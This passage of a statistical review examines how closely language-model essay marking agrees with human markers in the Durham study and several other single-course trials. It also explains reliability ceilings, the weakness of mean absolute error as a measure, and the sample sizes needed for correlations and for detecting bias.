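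The same arithmetic limits how closely any model's marks could correlate with the human averages. A judge whose marks matched the true scores perfectly would reach a correlation of √0.22, or 0.47. Yeadon, Agra and colleagues' published variance analysis gives a slightly higher reliability of 0.24, which raises the limit to 0.49. A better model could not be expected to exceed about 0.5 with these reference marks. The blind committee's confidence interval stops at 0.34, so the committee was probably not a perfect judge of whatever the human markers had in common.

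These estimates are uncertain because the agreement among the human markers was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If the markers shared no view of the essays' order, a model had no common ranking to match. If the intraclass correlation were 0.11, the top of its confidence interval, the expected correlation would rise to roughly 0.3 for the sixth human and roughly 0.7 for the perfect judge.

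Researchers have turned this kind of comparison into formal tests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a procedure for deciding whether a model can replace a human annotator. The procedure leaves out each human in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining humans about as well as that person did. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) developed a version for data in which different people judged different items. Their test draws a panel of human judgements for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement within the panel grows by more than a set margin, which is 10% by default.

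Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, and the Durham figures show why. If the intraclass correlation of 0.035 is used in place of the test's own measure of agreement, disagreement among the humans is 0.965 and the margin is nearly 0.1. A model could then lower agreement below zero and still pass, so random marks at about the right level could qualify as a replacement for a human marker.

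### A fairer comparison for the size of the errors

Yeadon and colleagues compare the models' errors with the average gap between two human markers, which was 6.84 marks. They conclude that the blind committee's error was about double that gap, and that with exemplars the committee came closer to the reference than the human markers came to one another. But the reference is an average of five marks, which varies less than the single marks used to measure the human gap.

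If markers' errors are independent and of similar size, the expected gap between a new marker and the average of five is √0.6, or 0.77, times the gap between two single markers. The fairer human gap to compare the models with is therefore 5.3 marks. The blind committee was about two and a half times that far from the reference. With exemplars, four of the five models were less than 5.3 marks from the reference, but Claude was 5.9 marks away.

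Coming closer to the reference marks than a human did is a weak achievement here, because averaging had left little variation in those marks. The published figures imply that the 60 script averages had a standard deviation of only about 2.4 marks. If they followed a bell curve, a marker who gave every script 66.3 would have had a mean absolute error of about 1.9, which no model matched in any condition. Even a marker who knew only that UK averages tend to be around 65, as Yeadon, Agra and colleagues point out, and gave every script that mark would have had an error of about 2.2.

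The following table sets these imaginary markers beside the committee. All the figures for imaginary markers are calculated from the published results.

| Marker | Mean absolute error | Correlation with the human averages |
|---|---|---|
| Committee, blind | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Committee, exemplars | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| A sixth human | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| The same mark, 66.3, for every script | 1.9 | undefined |
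| Random marks around 64, standard deviation 2 | 3.1 | 0 |
| A perfect judge of the true scores | 1.7 | 0.5 |

A marker that read the scripts perfectly would have an error only about 0.2 marks lower than one that didn't read them at all. A random number generator with suitable settings would have matched the error the committee made when given exemplars. Mean absolute error on these scripts therefore measures almost nothing except whether a marker's marks are at the right level and close together.

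It is fair to compare the models in the exemplar condition with a constant marker who knows the human average in advance, because they had practically the same information. The five exemplars' marks averaged 66.4. A model that ignored the essays and gave each one that mark would have had a lower error than every model in the study.

### Why these exemplars could not teach the order

The exemplars had human marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20, equivalent to 61, 65, 67, 68 and 71 out of 100. The models could award only whole marks out of 20, so 12, 13 and 14 covered the range from the 5th percentile to the 95th. A model that followed the examples would probably give almost every essay one of those three marks.

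The examples were also an unreliable guide to quality. The average marks had a reliability of 0.24, so only about a quarter of the difference between two scripts' averages is likely to be real. The top and bottom examples were labelled ten marks apart, but the best estimate of the real gap is about two and a half marks. If marks and errors follow bell curves, there is about a three in ten chance that the example at the 25th percentile was really better than the one at the 75th.

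Another problem is that the human markers had judged each script as a whole, so the mark shown with an individual exemplar essay appears to be the script's mark divided by five. If a student wrote one excellent answer and four mediocre ones, the excellent essay would have been shown with a mediocre mark.

Yeadon and colleagues warn that exemplars in open-ended marking may improve superficial agreement while undermining real discrimination between essays. The first claim fits the data well, but the second is harder to support because the blind models showed no clear discrimination to undermine. Exemplars whose marks several people had independently agreed on might also fail to improve a model's ranking, but this result is little evidence either way, because the five used here could hardly have improved it.

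### The same models on questions and plots

The same researchers had the models mark two other kinds of physics work, and the models ranked both kinds well. The first kind was structured questions, which have a correct answer or derivation. When single models marked 771 Durham exam questions blind, their rho against the question setters' marks ranged from 0.61 to 0.69. For another 1,151 questions from school exams and textbooks, the committee's rho was 0.85 blind and 0.89 with the official solutions.

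The researchers also supplied deliberately false solutions, made, for example, by flipping a sign or multiplying the answer by ten. The committee's average error rose from 13% of the available marks to 32%, and on five questions all the models gave zero to answers that the humans had marked as fully correct. The committee still ranked the answers in much the same order as the humans, with a rho of 0.77. The essay exemplars, by contrast, brought the overall level of the marks into line with the human marks but produced no agreement on ranking.

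The second kind was scientific plots from a laboratory course. The 100 submissions contained 1,400 plots, and each plot was scored from 0 to 5. Three of the models could accept images. Their rho values were 0.84, 0.88 and 0.91. Their average errors ranged from 4.2 to 7.1 marks out of 70, which overlapped with the differences of 2.4 to 5.2 marks between human markers.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, the researchers attribute the contrast to what they call criterion-referenceability, the extent to which markers can state the features that justify a mark and apply them consistently. Markers can check whether a plot has labelled axes and sensible units, but for an essay on Popper and Kuhn they must weigh content, argument and style against one another. In the later version, the researchers put the condition more simply, as whether human markers themselves give stable judgements that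 separate good work from bad.

Both explanations are plausible, but the three sets of work also differed greatly in how much their quality varied. Human marks for the plots had a standard deviation of 21.8 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for the essays. Much of the spread in plot marks came from whether a student or an AI produced the work. Students' plot submissions averaged 64.3 out of 70, and AI-generated ones 40.7. These figures imply that if a marker gave every student submission the same total and every AI submission the same lower total, those totals would correlate with the human marks at about 0.77.

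The structured questions had a similar advantage. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written all the answers, many of them plainly right and many plainly wrong. Yeadon and colleagues accept that these answers may have been easier for models to mark than real students' work. The comparison shows that the models can rank physics work when the differences are large and visible, but it doesn't separate the effect of clear criteria from the effect of larger differences between answers.

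### Did the AI-written essays distort the result?

A language model wrote half of the essays. In this study, the marking models gave those essays lower marks than student essays in nearly every condition, contrary to the worry that models might favour machine prose. In the blind condition, the committee's error was 5.4 marks larger on the AI-written essays.

The human markers, by contrast, gave similar marks to scripts by students and by GPT-4. Yeadon, Agra and colleagues found averages of 66.9 for students and 65.7 for GPT-4. This difference was not statistically significant, and the later analysis found an even smaller one. When the markers then guessed who had written each script, they were right only 57% to 68% of the time.

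A penalty that the humans did not apply must move the models' ranking away from theirs, but the effect is too small to explain the near-zero correlation (rho = 0.09). The blind marks vary so widely that a gap of 5.4 marks between two groups of equal size accounts for less than a tenth of the variance, so removing it would hardly change the correlation.

AI authorship may have mattered more by making the scripts similar in quality. Yeadon and colleagues say they included AI-written essays to widen the range of quality, but the AI and human essays received nearly the same average mark, so mixing them did not widen the range as it did for the plots. One model working from similar prompts may well produce essays of similar quality. In an earlier trial on the same kind of assessment, *The Death of the Short-Form Physics Essay in the Coming AI Revolution* (Yeadon, Inyang and colleagues, 2022) reported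 an average of 71 for AI submissions, with a spread of 2 marks, compared with a module average of 71 and a spread of 5.

### A poor task for ranking

Yeadon and colleagues describe the task as a "weak instrument for stable rank ordering" and treat the disagreement among the human markers as one of the study's findings. They argue that if experienced markers cannot rank the work consistently, more guidance or examples are unlikely to let a model recover a valid order. They do not conclude that language models are inherently bad at marking essays.

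The published figures support this reading and help explain why the instrument is weak. Agreed differences between scripts accounted for less than 4% of the variance in single human marks. About two fifths came from some markers being harsher than others, and more than half from disagreements about particular scripts. The agreed differences had a standard deviation of only about 1.2 marks, on a scale where markers scored each criterion in steps of five.

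The Durham correlation was so low largely because the scripts received such similar marks. Careless marking is a less likely cause. Once each marker's general harshness or generosity is removed, the typical error in a single mark is about 4.7, no worse than the 5 marks assumed in the earlier example about Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. If markers with this error had marked work as varied as Nottingham's, with a standard deviation of 6.8, their marks would have correlated at about 0.5.

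The data cannot show whether that similarity is real or comes from markers who kept to the middle of the scale when they were unsure. The essays' short length probably contributes either way. A student who defines a problem, mentions a philosopher or two and reaches a conclusion in 300 words has little room left to develop an argument that would set the essay apart.

Models may also do worst on borderline work. In *When Humans Can't Agree, Neither Can Machines*, Henkel, Vanacore and Roberts tested models on a reading assessment in which pupils retell a story. The models did well on cases that were easy to grade and poorly on ambiguous ones. If nearly every script in a pool is a decent 2:1, most of the cases are hard.

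Asking for only a number may have understated how well the models can mark. When the researchers let DeepSeek reason step by step on the school and textbook questions, its blind error fell from about 19% of the available marks to 11%. They ran that check only on structured questions, where careful working can expose an arithmetical slip. An essay on whether the public should believe scientists has fewer such slips to find, and even a large improvement in the model's judgement would have been difficult to detect against these reference marks.

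## What have other studies of single courses found?

Several other research teams have run trials like Durham's, mostly with work from a single course. The models' average marks for university essays were often close to the human averages, but the two essay studies that measured rank agreement found weak or no agreement. The studies that found stronger agreement mostly used exam questions and other tasks with more structured answers.

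Five of the trials used essays. Kay and colleagues, discussed earlier, used bioscience essays from a UK university. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on essays by psychology students in Italy. *Grading the Graders* (Wetzler, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of ChatGPT on essays by psychology students at the US Military Academy. *Large Language Models in Student Assessment* (Lundgren, 2024) tested GPT-4 on political science essays in Sweden. *Can AI Grade Like a Human?* (Zacharis and Papadakis, 2025) compared an AI system with two human markers in teacher education in Greece.

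Two studies with a reputation for more favourable results used work other than essays. *Grading exams using large language models* (Flodén, 2024) used exam answers, and *Who Is the Most Accurate Evaluator?* (Usher and Faraon) used group projects.

| Study | Work marked | Models | Human markers | Scale | Agreement with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kay and colleagues | 50 first-year bioscience essays | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 Instant | One per essay | 0–100 | Averages from 3.6 below to 7.3 above; single essays from 24 below to 21 above |
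| Gaggioli and colleagues | 67 master's psychology essays | Claude 3.5, DeepSeek Prover v2, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4, Mistral 24B | Two | 0–30 | Rho from −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Lundgren | 60 master's political science essays | GPT-4 | Course teachers | 1–7 | Rho from 0.10 to 0.32 |
| Zacharis and Papadakis | 91 teacher education essays | One AI system | Two per essay | Shared rubric | Intraclass correlation 0.28 and 0.41, against 0.88 between the humans |
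| Wetzler and colleagues | 186 first-year psychology essays | ChatGPT 3.5 and 4o | Eight instructors | 0–100 | Similar averages for 4o; single essays up to 27 marks apart |
| Flodén | 463 answers from three master's exams | ChatGPT 3.5 | Course teachers | Exam points and grades | 70% of exam scores within 10%; same grade for 30% |
| Usher and Faraon | Group projects by 184 undergraduates | ChatGPT | One instructor | 0–100 | Pearson correlation 0.24 |

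### Four ways of prompting ChatGPT

Kay and colleagues began with 450 essays of about 1,500 words, on 21 different questions, and picked 50 that covered as wide a range of marks as the pool allowed. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria, and a fixed weighting turned those marks into an overall mark. Two versions of ChatGPT marked the same criteria, and the researchers applied the same weighting. They tried four conditions:

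- In condition A, ChatGPT had the rubric and marked each essay without access to the others.
- In condition B, it had the same rubric but marked the essays one after another in a single chat.
- In condition C, the researchers added human marks.
- In condition D, they added human marks and the human markers' written feedback.

Putting all the essays in one chat (condition B) raised ChatGPT's average marks considerably. The human average was 66.1. GPT-4o's average was 1.2 marks higher than that in condition A, which was not a statistically significant difference, and 7.1 marks higher in condition B. GPT-5.1's average was 3.6 marks below the human average in condition A and 7.3 above it in condition B. Both versions' marks were also closest together in condition B. Kay and colleagues suspect that the marks drifted upwards as the chat went on, but they did not analyse the order in which ChatGPT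 gave them. A lecturer who pastes a whole class's essays into one chat could therefore get an average six to eleven marks higher than a colleague who opens a new chat for each essay.

In conditions C and D, the models' averages were 2 to 5.2 marks above the human average. GPT-4o's average was closer to the human average when it was given only the rubric.

Differences were also larger on individual criteria than in the overall marks. GPT-4o's average for content was 16.1 marks above the human average in condition B, and its average for presentation was 8 marks below the human average in condition A. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in a weighted total, so a student could get a reasonable overall mark but misleading marks for the separate criteria.

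For individual essays, ChatGPT's overall marks ranged from 24 below the academic's to 21 above. A gap of 24 marks would turn a 70, which is a First, into a 46, which is a Third. These are the most extreme of 400 comparisons, eight for each essay, and extremes grow with the number of comparisons. If two human markers each made independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 marks, as in the earlier example, their largest gap in either direction would typically be about 16 marks over 50 essays and 21 over 400. These figures, calculated for this report, suggest that a second academic might have produced gaps not much smaller than ChatGPT's.

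Random variation between runs accounts for little of the disagreement. The researchers had each version mark 15 of the essays five times in condition A, starting a new chat each time. For overall marks, the intraclass correlation between runs was 0.97 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for GPT-5.1, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5 and 2.0 marks respectively. Marks for individual criteria were less stable, especially with GPT-5.1, whose intraclass correlation for credibility was only 0.50.

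### What does a slope of 0.038 mean?

Kay and colleagues also fitted a model that predicts ChatGPT's mark from the academic's. The predicted mark rose by only 0.038 for each extra mark the academic gave, so two essays the academic marked at 50 and 80 would have predicted marks about one mark apart. They conclude that ChatGPT may broadly distinguish better essays from weaker ones but uses a narrower range of marks.

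ChatGPT's marks had between 28% and 76% of the spread of the human marks, so compression alone would reduce the slope only to between 0.28 and 0.76. The actual slope was lower. Taken at face value, it suggests an average correlation of roughly 0.05 to 0.14 by the earlier formula, which would mean that ChatGPT and the human markers hardly agreed on the order of the essays.

The structure of the researchers' model could change this reading. They fitted it to marks for separate criteria, so each essay contributed many marks. If the model also estimates a baseline for each essay, that baseline absorbs most of the differences between essays in ChatGPT's marks, including any that match differences in the academic's marks. The slope would then mainly measure whether ChatGPT and the academic agreed on which criteria each essay met best and worst. It could be near zero even if the two agreed well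 about which essays were best.

The article describes an essay effect of this kind in its model of averages and spread, but doesn't mention one for the slope model. It also does not report a rank correlation, which would have directly measured how well ChatGPT ranks the essays. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT predicts one academic's marks poorly, but much weaker evidence about whether it ranks essays well.

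Cardiff University announced the study under the title *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), which goes further than the evidence. The study covered one module and compared two versions of one chatbot with a single human mark for each essay. Without a second human mark, the researchers could measure agreement with an academic but not accuracy. Kay and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that future studies use a consensus of several markers.

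### The model that gave half the essays the same mark

The Italian essays each proposed an original psychological intervention in 2,500 to 3,000 words. Gaggioli and colleagues told the models to act as an expert university professor in the subject and to give marks for pertinence, coherence, originality and feasibility, with a maximum total of 30. Each model marked every essay three times, and the researchers averaged the three marks before comparing the rankings.

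None of the models ranked the essays as the human markers had. Rho for the total marks was 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.05 for Claude and between −0.03 and zero for the others. Quadratic weighted kappa was between −0.04 and 0.02. Of the 21 rank correlations that the researchers could calculate for totals and single criteria, only Claude's 0.27 for originality was statistically significant. With that many tests, chance alone would produce about one significant result.

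DeepSeek looks much better when judged by the size of its errors, but the human marks varied so little that small errors were easy to achieve. Its average error was 1.67 marks out of 30, and its average mark was within half a mark of the human average. The human marks had a standard deviation of just 2.17. If they followed a bell curve, a marker who gave every essay the average human mark would have had an average error of about 1.7.

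DeepSeek came close to being that constant marker. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile of its marks were all 27, so at least half the essays received exactly 27. The human median was also 27, and a constant mark has the smallest average error when it equals the human median. The study used DeepSeek Prover v2, which was built to prove mathematical theorems. It had the lowest error of the five models, but its rho was −0.01.

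The other models also used very little of the scale. Their standard deviations ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, roughly a quarter to a third of the human figure. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 gave every essay full marks for pertinence, so their marks on that criterion could not rank the essays.

The models' rankings in the Italian study were also inconsistent from one run to the next. Gaggioli and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement among several rankings to 1 for complete agreement. The highest value for total marks was 0.42, and none was statistically significant. Three unrelated rankings without ties would average about 0.33. At Durham, by contrast, DeepSeek's ranking was stable but differed from the humans'.

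The models agreed with one another slightly more than with the human markers. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.20 with one another and 0.02 with the human ranking. Both figures are this report's own averages of the published correlations.

Two people had marked each essay independently, but nobody recorded which marks came from whom, so the researchers could not calculate how closely the two agreed or tell how well another lecturer would have done. The human marks were also close together, with the middle half of the essays receiving between 25 and 28.

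### Political science essays on a seven-point scale

Lundgren's study is older, from when GPT-4 was the most capable GPT model available to the public. The 60 essays were research papers of about 3,500 words on the effects of a policy or agreement in one country. Lundgren tried a basic prompt, one with a grading matrix, one with two graded papers as a guide, and one with the matrix, the papers and the expected distribution of grades.

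| Marker | Average | Standard deviation | Pearson correlation | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human teachers | 4.95 | 1.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 5.60 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4, grading matrix | 5.03 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4, graded papers | 5.30 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4, everything | 5.17 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.13 |

The grading matrix brought GPT-4's average closest to the human average, but its grades hardly varied. If all the grades were whole numbers, an average of 5.03 and a standard deviation of 0.45 mean that at least 48 of the 60 essays got a 5. The rho of 0.30 therefore depends on the 12 or fewer essays that got a different grade. Even when the prompt included the expected distribution, the spread of GPT-4's grades was only a little over half that of the human grades.

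With the graded papers, the Pearson correlation was the highest of the four, while rho was the lowest. Pearson's measure gives extra weight to essays with unusually high or low grades, so a few of these may have produced most of the 0.43 while the order of the rest remained close to random. The example papers appear to have helped if judged by Pearson alone and to have done harm if judged by rho alone, but 60 essays are too few to be confident of either.

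Lundgren points out that no second human graded the essays, so GPT-4's agreement with the teachers might have been no worse than another teacher's.

### A reliable human reference

Poor human marking is unlikely to explain the Greek results. Two trained members of faculty independently marked all 91 essays, and their intraclass correlation was 0.884. A marker who always gave the true score should correlate with either of them at about 0.94. The AI system's intraclass correlations with the same two people were only 0.406 and 0.279.

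Zacharis and Papadakis report that the system's marks were on average 2.71 to 3.32 points higher than the humans' and closer together. The version of the intraclass correlation they used falls when one marker is more generous or harsher than another, as it did for the harsh marker in the five-essay example. The Greek figures therefore show that the AI system could not replace either human marker, but not how much of the disagreement came from ranking the essays differently.

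The study's kappa values for the AI system are harder to interpret, at 0.367 with one human marker and 0.017 with the other. Zacharis and Papadakis see this as a sign that human grading lacks standardisation, yet their two markers agreed unusually well. The difference may arise because this kappa counted only exact matches. If so, one human marking slightly more severely than the other could have turned many of the system's matches into slightly different marks.

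Wetzler and colleagues provide better evidence on compression. Their instructors had met to align their standards before marking, and the ChatGPT prompt included the same detailed rubric. ChatGPT 4o's average mark was close to the instructors' 83.8. The researchers divided the essays into four groups by the average of the human and machine marks. In the lowest group, ChatGPT's marks were 4.0 points higher than the instructors', and in the highest group they were 4.7 points lower.

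Sorting essays by one marker's marks can make the other marker seem more reluctant to give very high or low marks than they are. Sorting by the average of both marks largely removes this effect because it treats the two markers alike. The remaining pattern reflects a real difference in the spread of their marks, though noise in the instructors' marks may have caused part of that difference. Like the Greek results, this pattern doesn't show whether ChatGPT put the essays in the right order.

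### How favourable are the favourable studies?

Flodén's results are encouraging, particularly for a model as old as ChatGPT 3.5. The model's scores for whole exams were within 10% of the teachers' scores for 70% of the exams and within 5% for 31%. In interviews, the teachers were surprised at how well its marks matched their own. Flodén argues that two human markers might well have differed by as much.

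Agreement on grades was lower. ChatGPT gave the same grade as the teacher for 30% of exams and an adjacent grade for another 45%, so it was two or more grades away from the teacher for a quarter of them. Closeness of scores is also a weak measure, because a marker could achieve it by giving every exam the same score. For example, if exam scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented figure, but not an unusual one), a marker who gave every exam the average would come within 10 points for 68% of them.

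In Usher and Faraon's conference paper, ChatGPT's marks had a correlation of only 0.24 with the instructor's, compared with 0.48 for marks given by other students on the course. This is less favourable to ChatGPT than the work's reputation suggests. Kay and colleagues cite the work for reasonable alignment between human and machine marks, and the abstract of the journal version, *Who grades best?*, emphasises that ChatGPT's alignment with the instructor improved as the projects got better.

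The projects were questionnaires that students designed in groups of three or four. ChatGPT gave them an average of 91.5, compared with the instructor's 83.1. Its marks were higher than the instructor's by an average of 14.2 points for the weakest third, 7.5 for the middle third and 2.5 for the best third. A marker who gave every project 91 would produce a similar pattern, because the instructor's marks for the best projects were near 91.

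Correlations within each third support the claim better. They rose from −0.06 for the weakest projects to 0.14 for the middle group and 0.40 for the best. But the researchers counted students rather than projects, and 55 students in groups of three or four would have produced fewer than twenty projects. The students also ran ChatGPT themselves and could continue the conversation after the set prompts, so conditions differed between projects.

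*LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) provides stronger evidence about ranking. GPT-5 and a human marker had a concordance correlation of 0.81 on questions linked to a syllabus. A marker who gave every answer the same mark would score zero on this measure. It is the Pearson correlation, reduced for any difference in the average or spread of the two sets of marks, so the Pearson correlation must have been at least 0.81.

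Good rank agreement is also possible on essays. *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024) compared several models with 37 teachers on German student essays, using ten criteria such as plot logic and expression. OpenAI's o1 had a rho of 0.74 with the teachers' overall scores. It did better on language than on content and tended to mark too high. Criteria such as plot logic suggest that the essays were closer to stories than to academic arguments, so the result may not carry over to university essays on policy or physics.

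### What separates high agreement from low?

These studies' results differ partly because they use different statistics. DeepSeek's marks for the Italian essays had a root mean squared error of 2.39. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 80% of its marks would have been within three points of the human mark, or 10% of the scale. On that measure, DeepSeek would seem to have done better than ChatGPT did in Flodén's study, even though DeepSeek's rho was −0.01. Studies that report only how close the marks were therefore can't be placed above or below studies that report rank agreement.

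The structure of the task probably matters as well. The syllabus-based questions and the structured physics questions at Durham both produced high correlations, and Kay and colleagues cite other work in which models did well on short texts and very poorly on doctoral work. Reviews that Corsi and colleagues discuss found the strongest agreement on standardised public collections of essays, and much weaker agreement on smaller sets from real classrooms. Flodén found that ChatGPT marked general questions better than questions closely tied to the lectures, which may be one reason for the difference. A lecturer knows what the course covered and what students could be expected to add, while a model has only the prompt.

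A narrow range of marks helps to explain the Italian and Durham results, but it can't explain all the low figures. Lundgren's teachers used the seven-point scale quite fully, yet GPT-4's best rho was only 0.32. Kay and colleagues deliberately chose essays with widely spread marks. But in both studies, some of that spread may have come from the markers rather than the essays.

Newer models did not consistently do better on university work. GPT-5.1 was no closer to the academics' marks than GPT-4o in Kay and colleagues' rubric-only condition, and ChatGPT 3.5 produced one of the more favourable results. Differences between the tasks could easily hide any improvement.

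The quality of the human marks is the hardest explanation to assess, because only the Greek study, of the five essay studies in the table, reports how closely its human markers agreed. They agreed closely and the AI system still did badly, so reliable human marks do not guarantee high agreement with a machine. For the other four studies, we cannot tell how a second human marker would have compared with the model.

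## How much can a study of fifty or sixty essays show?

Most of the essay trials described so far used between 50 and 91 essays. That is enough to tell whether a model marks several points too harshly, but it leaves a rank correlation very uncertain. Lundgren's best prompt had a rank correlation of 0.32 with the Swedish teachers, and the best model in the Italian study had one of 0.09 for total marks. Even if the true correlations were equal, samples of 60 and 67 essays would produce a gap at least this large nearly one time in five, according to a calculation made for this report.

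### The margin of error around a correlation

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated a study many times with fresh essays, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For a correlation the range is lopsided, because a correlation of 0.8 can be only 0.2 too low but much more than 0.2 too high. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this in the 1920s by converting the correlation r to a scale on which the errors are symmetrical:

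z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

On that scale, with n essays, the interval is:

z ± 1.96 / √(n − 3)

The last step converts both ends back into correlations:

r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1)

A correlation of 0.5 from 50 essays has a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.68. The calculation uses Fisher's z scale, where 0.5 becomes 0.549 and the margin is 1.96/√47, or 0.286. This gives an interval of 0.263 to 0.835, which is then converted back to correlations.

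Fisher's formula was made for Pearson's correlation. Spearman's rho varies slightly more from sample to sample, particularly when it is high. Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed a wider margin for it:

z ± 1.96 × √((1 + rho²/2) / (n − 3))

They tested this on 20,000 simulated samples for each of several correlations and sample sizes. For correlations up to 0.9, the intervals contained the true value in 95% to 96% of samples. The adjustment makes no practical difference when the correlation is near zero, so the plain Fisher intervals that Yeadon and colleagues reported for Durham are fine. The table, calculated for this report, gives the plain and adjusted intervals around a rho of 0.5.

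| Essays | Fisher interval | Bonett-Wright interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 | 0.05 to 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 | 0.24 to 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.34 to 0.63 | 0.33 to 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.42 to 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

If a study of 50 essays finds a rho of 0.5, the model may barely follow the human ranking, or it may agree with it more closely than two human markers often agree with each other. The margin of error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of essays, so halving it takes about four times as many.

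According to Bonett and Wright, estimating a correlation (rho) of 0.5 to within about 0.1 takes 246 essays. It takes 382 if rho is 0.1, but only 72 if it is 0.8. A small study can therefore be quite informative when agreement is very strong, but agreement on university essays has rarely been that strong.

Schönbrodt and Perugini (2013), in *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?*, reached a similar number with a different method. They simulated researchers who recalculate a correlation after each new participant, and recorded the sample size from which it stayed within 0.1 of the true value. For a true correlation of 0.5, 80% of the simulated studies had settled by 143 participants and 95% by 275. In one of their real datasets, the correlation between two questionnaire scales was 0.69 after 20 people and 0.26 after 274. They generally advise that samples should approach 250.

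Estimating a model's correlation with the true scores takes even more essays, because correcting for noisy human marks magnifies the sampling error as well as the correlation. *At what sample size do latent variable correlations stabilize?* (2019) estimated that correlations free of measurement error need close to 490 cases to stabilize in typical research.

### Why bias is easier to detect

Bias is an average, so its margin of error is simpler:

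margin = 1.96 × (standard deviation of the errors) / √n

Suppose a model's marks are 4 too low on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 8 marks. With 16 essays, the 95% margin of error is 3.9 marks, so the interval runs from −7.9 to −0.1. The interval just excludes zero, so the result is called statistically significant.

Sixteen essays are enough to detect a bias of 4 marks if the sample shows the full bias. About half of all samples would show less, so a researcher who wants an 80% chance of a significant result needs about 32 essays. A bias of 14 marks, like the one at Durham, would be obvious from a handful of essays.

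A rho of 0.5 also becomes significant at about 16 essays, so bias has no advantage over rho if the only question is whether the true value is zero. But universities need to know how large each quantity is. With 50 essays, the margin of error on the bias in this example is 2.2 marks, less than the step from 62 to 65 on the scales that Corsi and colleagues describe. With the same 50 essays, a measured rho of 0.5 could reflect a true value anywhere between 0.24 and 0.69.

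Random noise in the human marks pulls rho towards zero but not the bias, though it does widen the margin around the bias.

### How many essays does it take to find a bias?

In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, an ICCS conference paper, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) tested language models on three large public essay collections. ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils, each with one overall score from 1 to 6. ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5 on six traits such as grammar and cohesion. DREsS has 8,487 essays, also by learners of English, scored from 1 to 5 on content, organisation and language.

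The researchers told five freely downloadable models to act as expert essay graders. One prompt, "keywords", gave only the names of the traits and the scale, while the other, "guidelines", gave the full rubric. For each combination of model, trait, prompt and part of a collection, they began with five essays and added five at a time. At each size they drew 10,000 bootstrap samples (random re-drawings from the same essays, with repeats allowed) to calculate a 95% interval for the bias. They recorded the first size at which the interval excluded zero.

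The median was 10 essays for ASAP 2.0 and 5 for the other two collections. Some combinations needed far more, up to 1,460, and two never reached significance. The table gives the results for the best model, Llama 3.1 70B. Where there are two numbers, they come from the two parts of the collection.

| Trait | Bias, keywords | Essays needed | Bias, guidelines | Essays needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
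| Grammar (ELLIPSE) | −1.04 | 5 | −0.95 | 5 |
| Conventions (ELLIPSE) | −1.05 | 5 | −1.03 | 5 |
| Phraseology (ELLIPSE) | −0.74 | 5 | −1.07 | 5 |
| Vocabulary (ELLIPSE) | −0.55 | 5, 10 | −0.67 | 5 |
| Syntax (ELLIPSE) | −0.48 | 10 | −0.73 | 5 |
| Cohesion (ELLIPSE) | −0.12 | 70, 85 | −0.55 | 10, 5 |
| Language (DREsS) | −0.50 | 20, 10 | −0.62 | 10, 5 |
| Organisation (DREsS) | −0.24 | 525, 25 | −0.40 | 155, 15 |
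| Content (DREsS) | 0.18 | 95, 100 | 0.02 | 340, not reached |
| Overall score (ASAP 2.0) | −0.39 | 20 | −0.05 | 515, 1,460 |

Kucia and colleagues conclude that very small samples can reveal bias on surface traits such as grammar, while detecting bias on traits such as content and organisation typically takes much larger ones. The size of the bias seems to matter more than the type of trait. Detecting bias on cohesion took 70 or 85 essays when the bias was −0.12, but only 5 or 10 when a different prompt produced a bias of −0.55.

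The margin formula gives much the same answer. For the overall score with guidelines, the published figures imply errors with a standard deviation of about 0.86. Detecting a bias of 0.05 would then take about 1,100 essays, which is between the two observed numbers. For grammar, the formula gives fewer than two essays, so the search reached its minimum at once. These figures are this report's own calculations.

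The published minimums are probably too low for planning a study. The search stopped at the first interval that excluded zero, so one unusual batch of essays could end it early. Bootstrap intervals based on five essays also tend to be too narrow. Detecting a bias takes fewer essays than estimating its size. With five essays, the margin of error on the grammar bias would be nearly 0.8 of a point either way on a five-point scale.

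That matters because Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating the bias from a small human-marked set and correcting for it. By a calculation from their figures, removing the whole grammar bias would raise quadratic weighted kappa from 0.20 to about 0.49, but it would not change the order of the essays.

### Could the Durham study have detected a good marker?

A study's power is its chance of producing a significant result when the effect is real. Power depends on the size of the effect, and at Durham the disagreement among the human markers made every possible effect small.

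Even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.47 with the five-marker averages, or 0.39 if we calculate it from the intraclass correlation instead of the average rho between markers. The higher figure is the better guide to ranking, because the intraclass correlation counts differences in markers' harshness as noise, and these can't change the order of the averages when every marker marks every script.

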